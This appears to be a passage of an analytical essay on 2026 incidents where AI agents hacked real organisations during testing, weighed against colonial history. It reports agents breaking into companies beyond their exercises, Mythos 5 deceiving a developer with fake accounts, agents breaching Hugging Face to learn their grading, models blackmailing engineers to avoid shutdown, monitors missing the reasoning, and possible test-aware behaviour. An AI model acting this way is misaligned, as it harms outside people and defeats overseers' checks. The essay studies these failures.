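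Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the model had received during the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent. It could recognize signs that systems were real, but it explained them away in the middle of a task. For instance, when security scanners installed its program, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

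The researchers then edited what the model had just seen and reran it from just before it committed to its plan. With stronger signs that the setting was real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of reruns, about as often as before. It reliably dropped its original route only after an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of reruns.

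An agent that doubts its victim exists can behave exactly like one that cares little about the victim. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit by finishing its task and does 10 units of harm if the target is real. If it gives the target a probability *p* of being real and the harm a weight *w*, it stops when 10*pw* is at least 1.

| Weight on the victim's loss | Chance of a real victim at which the agent stops |
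|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 20 percent |
| 0.2 | 50 percent |
| 0.1 | Only when certain |
| 0.05 | Never |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the reruns are informative. An agent that cared a lot about outsiders would have stopped once a real victim became fairly likely. Mythos 5 mostly continued until there was no doubt that the victim was real, like the agent with a weight of 0.1.

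Mythos 5 may instead have learned a rule in training against attacking real targets, with little concern for the people such attacks would hurt. An agent with only the rule has no reason to check whether a target is real, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. Spanish slavers had a similar incentive not to ask whether the people they seized were cannibals.

Mythos 5 could have foreseen the harm, so its case falls mostly under disregard. Opus 4.7 is harder to classify, because it recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often in reruns that contained clues that the attack was not allowed. The research model comes closest to unwitting harm. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was looking at a complete replica, and stopped when it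 recognized a real company's name. Its stopping may have been luck, since it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of reruns from the same point. But when researchers gave it a command for abandoning a broken exercise without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding its target gone.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), the technology writer Glyn Moody objects to describing such systems as if they were people. The objection is fair when applied to the word "rogue", but "disregard" can be used without assuming that an agent has feelings, because it describes how much the agent's behaviour changes when someone else stands to lose.

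### Other companies, and a case with false identities

Models from other developers have also hacked companies. Meta and Google confirmed the cases reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them.

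Mythos 5's behaviour in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks less innocent than the behaviour in Anthropic's four cases. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used false accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code. The institute told The Record that its own test design choices had partly enabled this, but that the behaviour showed signs of being "potentially deceptive". The model deceived the developer as a means to an end, so that part of the harm was deliberate.

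Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, regard such incidents mainly as security failures. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and they would spend additional money on control rather than on changing what models pursue. They also point out that the agents became notorious while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

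Better isolation would have stopped most of this, and Anthropic agrees that its own four incidents would not have happened in a properly sealed environment. But isolating a system doesn't show how it would treat people outside, which is what the comparison with the Americas is about. Monitoring has a related weakness. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the reasoning that nobody real was involved.

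### Training a model to care

Unlike the colonists, AI models have developers who can try to correct them, and there is good evidence that this can work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with a failure from the previous year, when models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, according to a passage of the research reproduced in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*.

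Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training one model on similar dilemmas with examples of good behaviour cut its blackmail rate only from 22 percent to 15. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 percent.

The researchers then tried training the model on conversations that looked much less like the test. In these, a human user faced the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and the model gave advice. According to the figures in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or a piece of one) worked as well as about 84 million tokens of imitation test cases. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training directly on cases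 like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

This is evidence against the view that training only teaches a model to behave well in situations its trainers check, because a model applied something it learned from advising other people to its own conduct. It also bears on Soares's comparison with evolution, in which good behaviour during training leaves open what a system's goals are. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that developers can influence which values a model acquires. They first had models read documents discussing the principles each was supposed to follow, then gave them identical training in good behaviour. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents.

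Some fixes also carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent proposed and tested training methods. The best methods still helped in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose problems that standard tests already measure, and no standard test for Mythos 5's behaviour existed before it happened.

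In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes some methods that did better than usual on particular tests.

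The 2026 incidents suggest one way good training can fail to carry over. By May, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The model knew who would suffer in those dilemmas, but in the security exercises it first had to decide whether anyone would suffer at all. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its program in the real repository would not be okay. In the same passage it wrongly concluded that the repository was probably simulated, so its sound ethical judgment did not stop it.

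Training may help with this too. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test it had kept out of the training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

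That makes the improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of their training or because they realize they are being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes the same problem with companies' published alignment tests, since training may simply have taught models to do well on them. Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for settling such disputes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing its thoughts down than earlier Claude models could.

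### Low risk because of limited ability

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

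METR agrees with Anthropic because present AI systems mostly can't do serious harm. That is a good reason to think they won't kill anyone this year, but it is almost no evidence about the colonial comparison, which concerns what happens after one side becomes much stronger. De Soto's failure to conquer the Southeast doesn't show that he would have ruled it kindly. To learn how a far more capable system would treat people, we would need to know whether present systems hold back when they could do serious harm and would gain by it.

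This protection is also temporary and hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities, although it thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects that take several weeks. In November, METR again judged a catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, this time the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

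Someone who thinks the models are decent can still accept all this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones.

### Findings that would change the comparison

The comparison would become much more apt if a model, on a task that didn't call for attacking anyone, concluded with certainty that real people would suffer and went ahead anyway, as Jackson did during the removals. None of Anthropic's four incidents goes that far, since Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the facts left no room for doubt. The comparison would also become more apt if models grew less restrained as they became more capable or more confident that nobody was watching, or if a model kept gathering money or computing power after it had enough for its task.

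The analogy would become less apt if the newer models' better behaviour held up when they showed no sign, in their reasoning or internal activity, of suspecting a test. Finding the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning would also weaken the analogy, because developers could then remove that cause. Anthropic looked for a single cause and didn't find one. It would be even more reassuring if a model that learned concern for people from something as mild as giving advice kept that concern when it had real power over them and could gain by ignoring them. Nobody can safely run that experiment at full scale, so the evidence will have to come from smaller versions.

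If the harm mostly disappears as models get better at telling a real setting from a simulated one, then the models of 2026 were making mistakes, and the better parallel is the traders who unknowingly carried smallpox. If the harm continues, the better parallel is the colonists who heard Montesinos and kept going.
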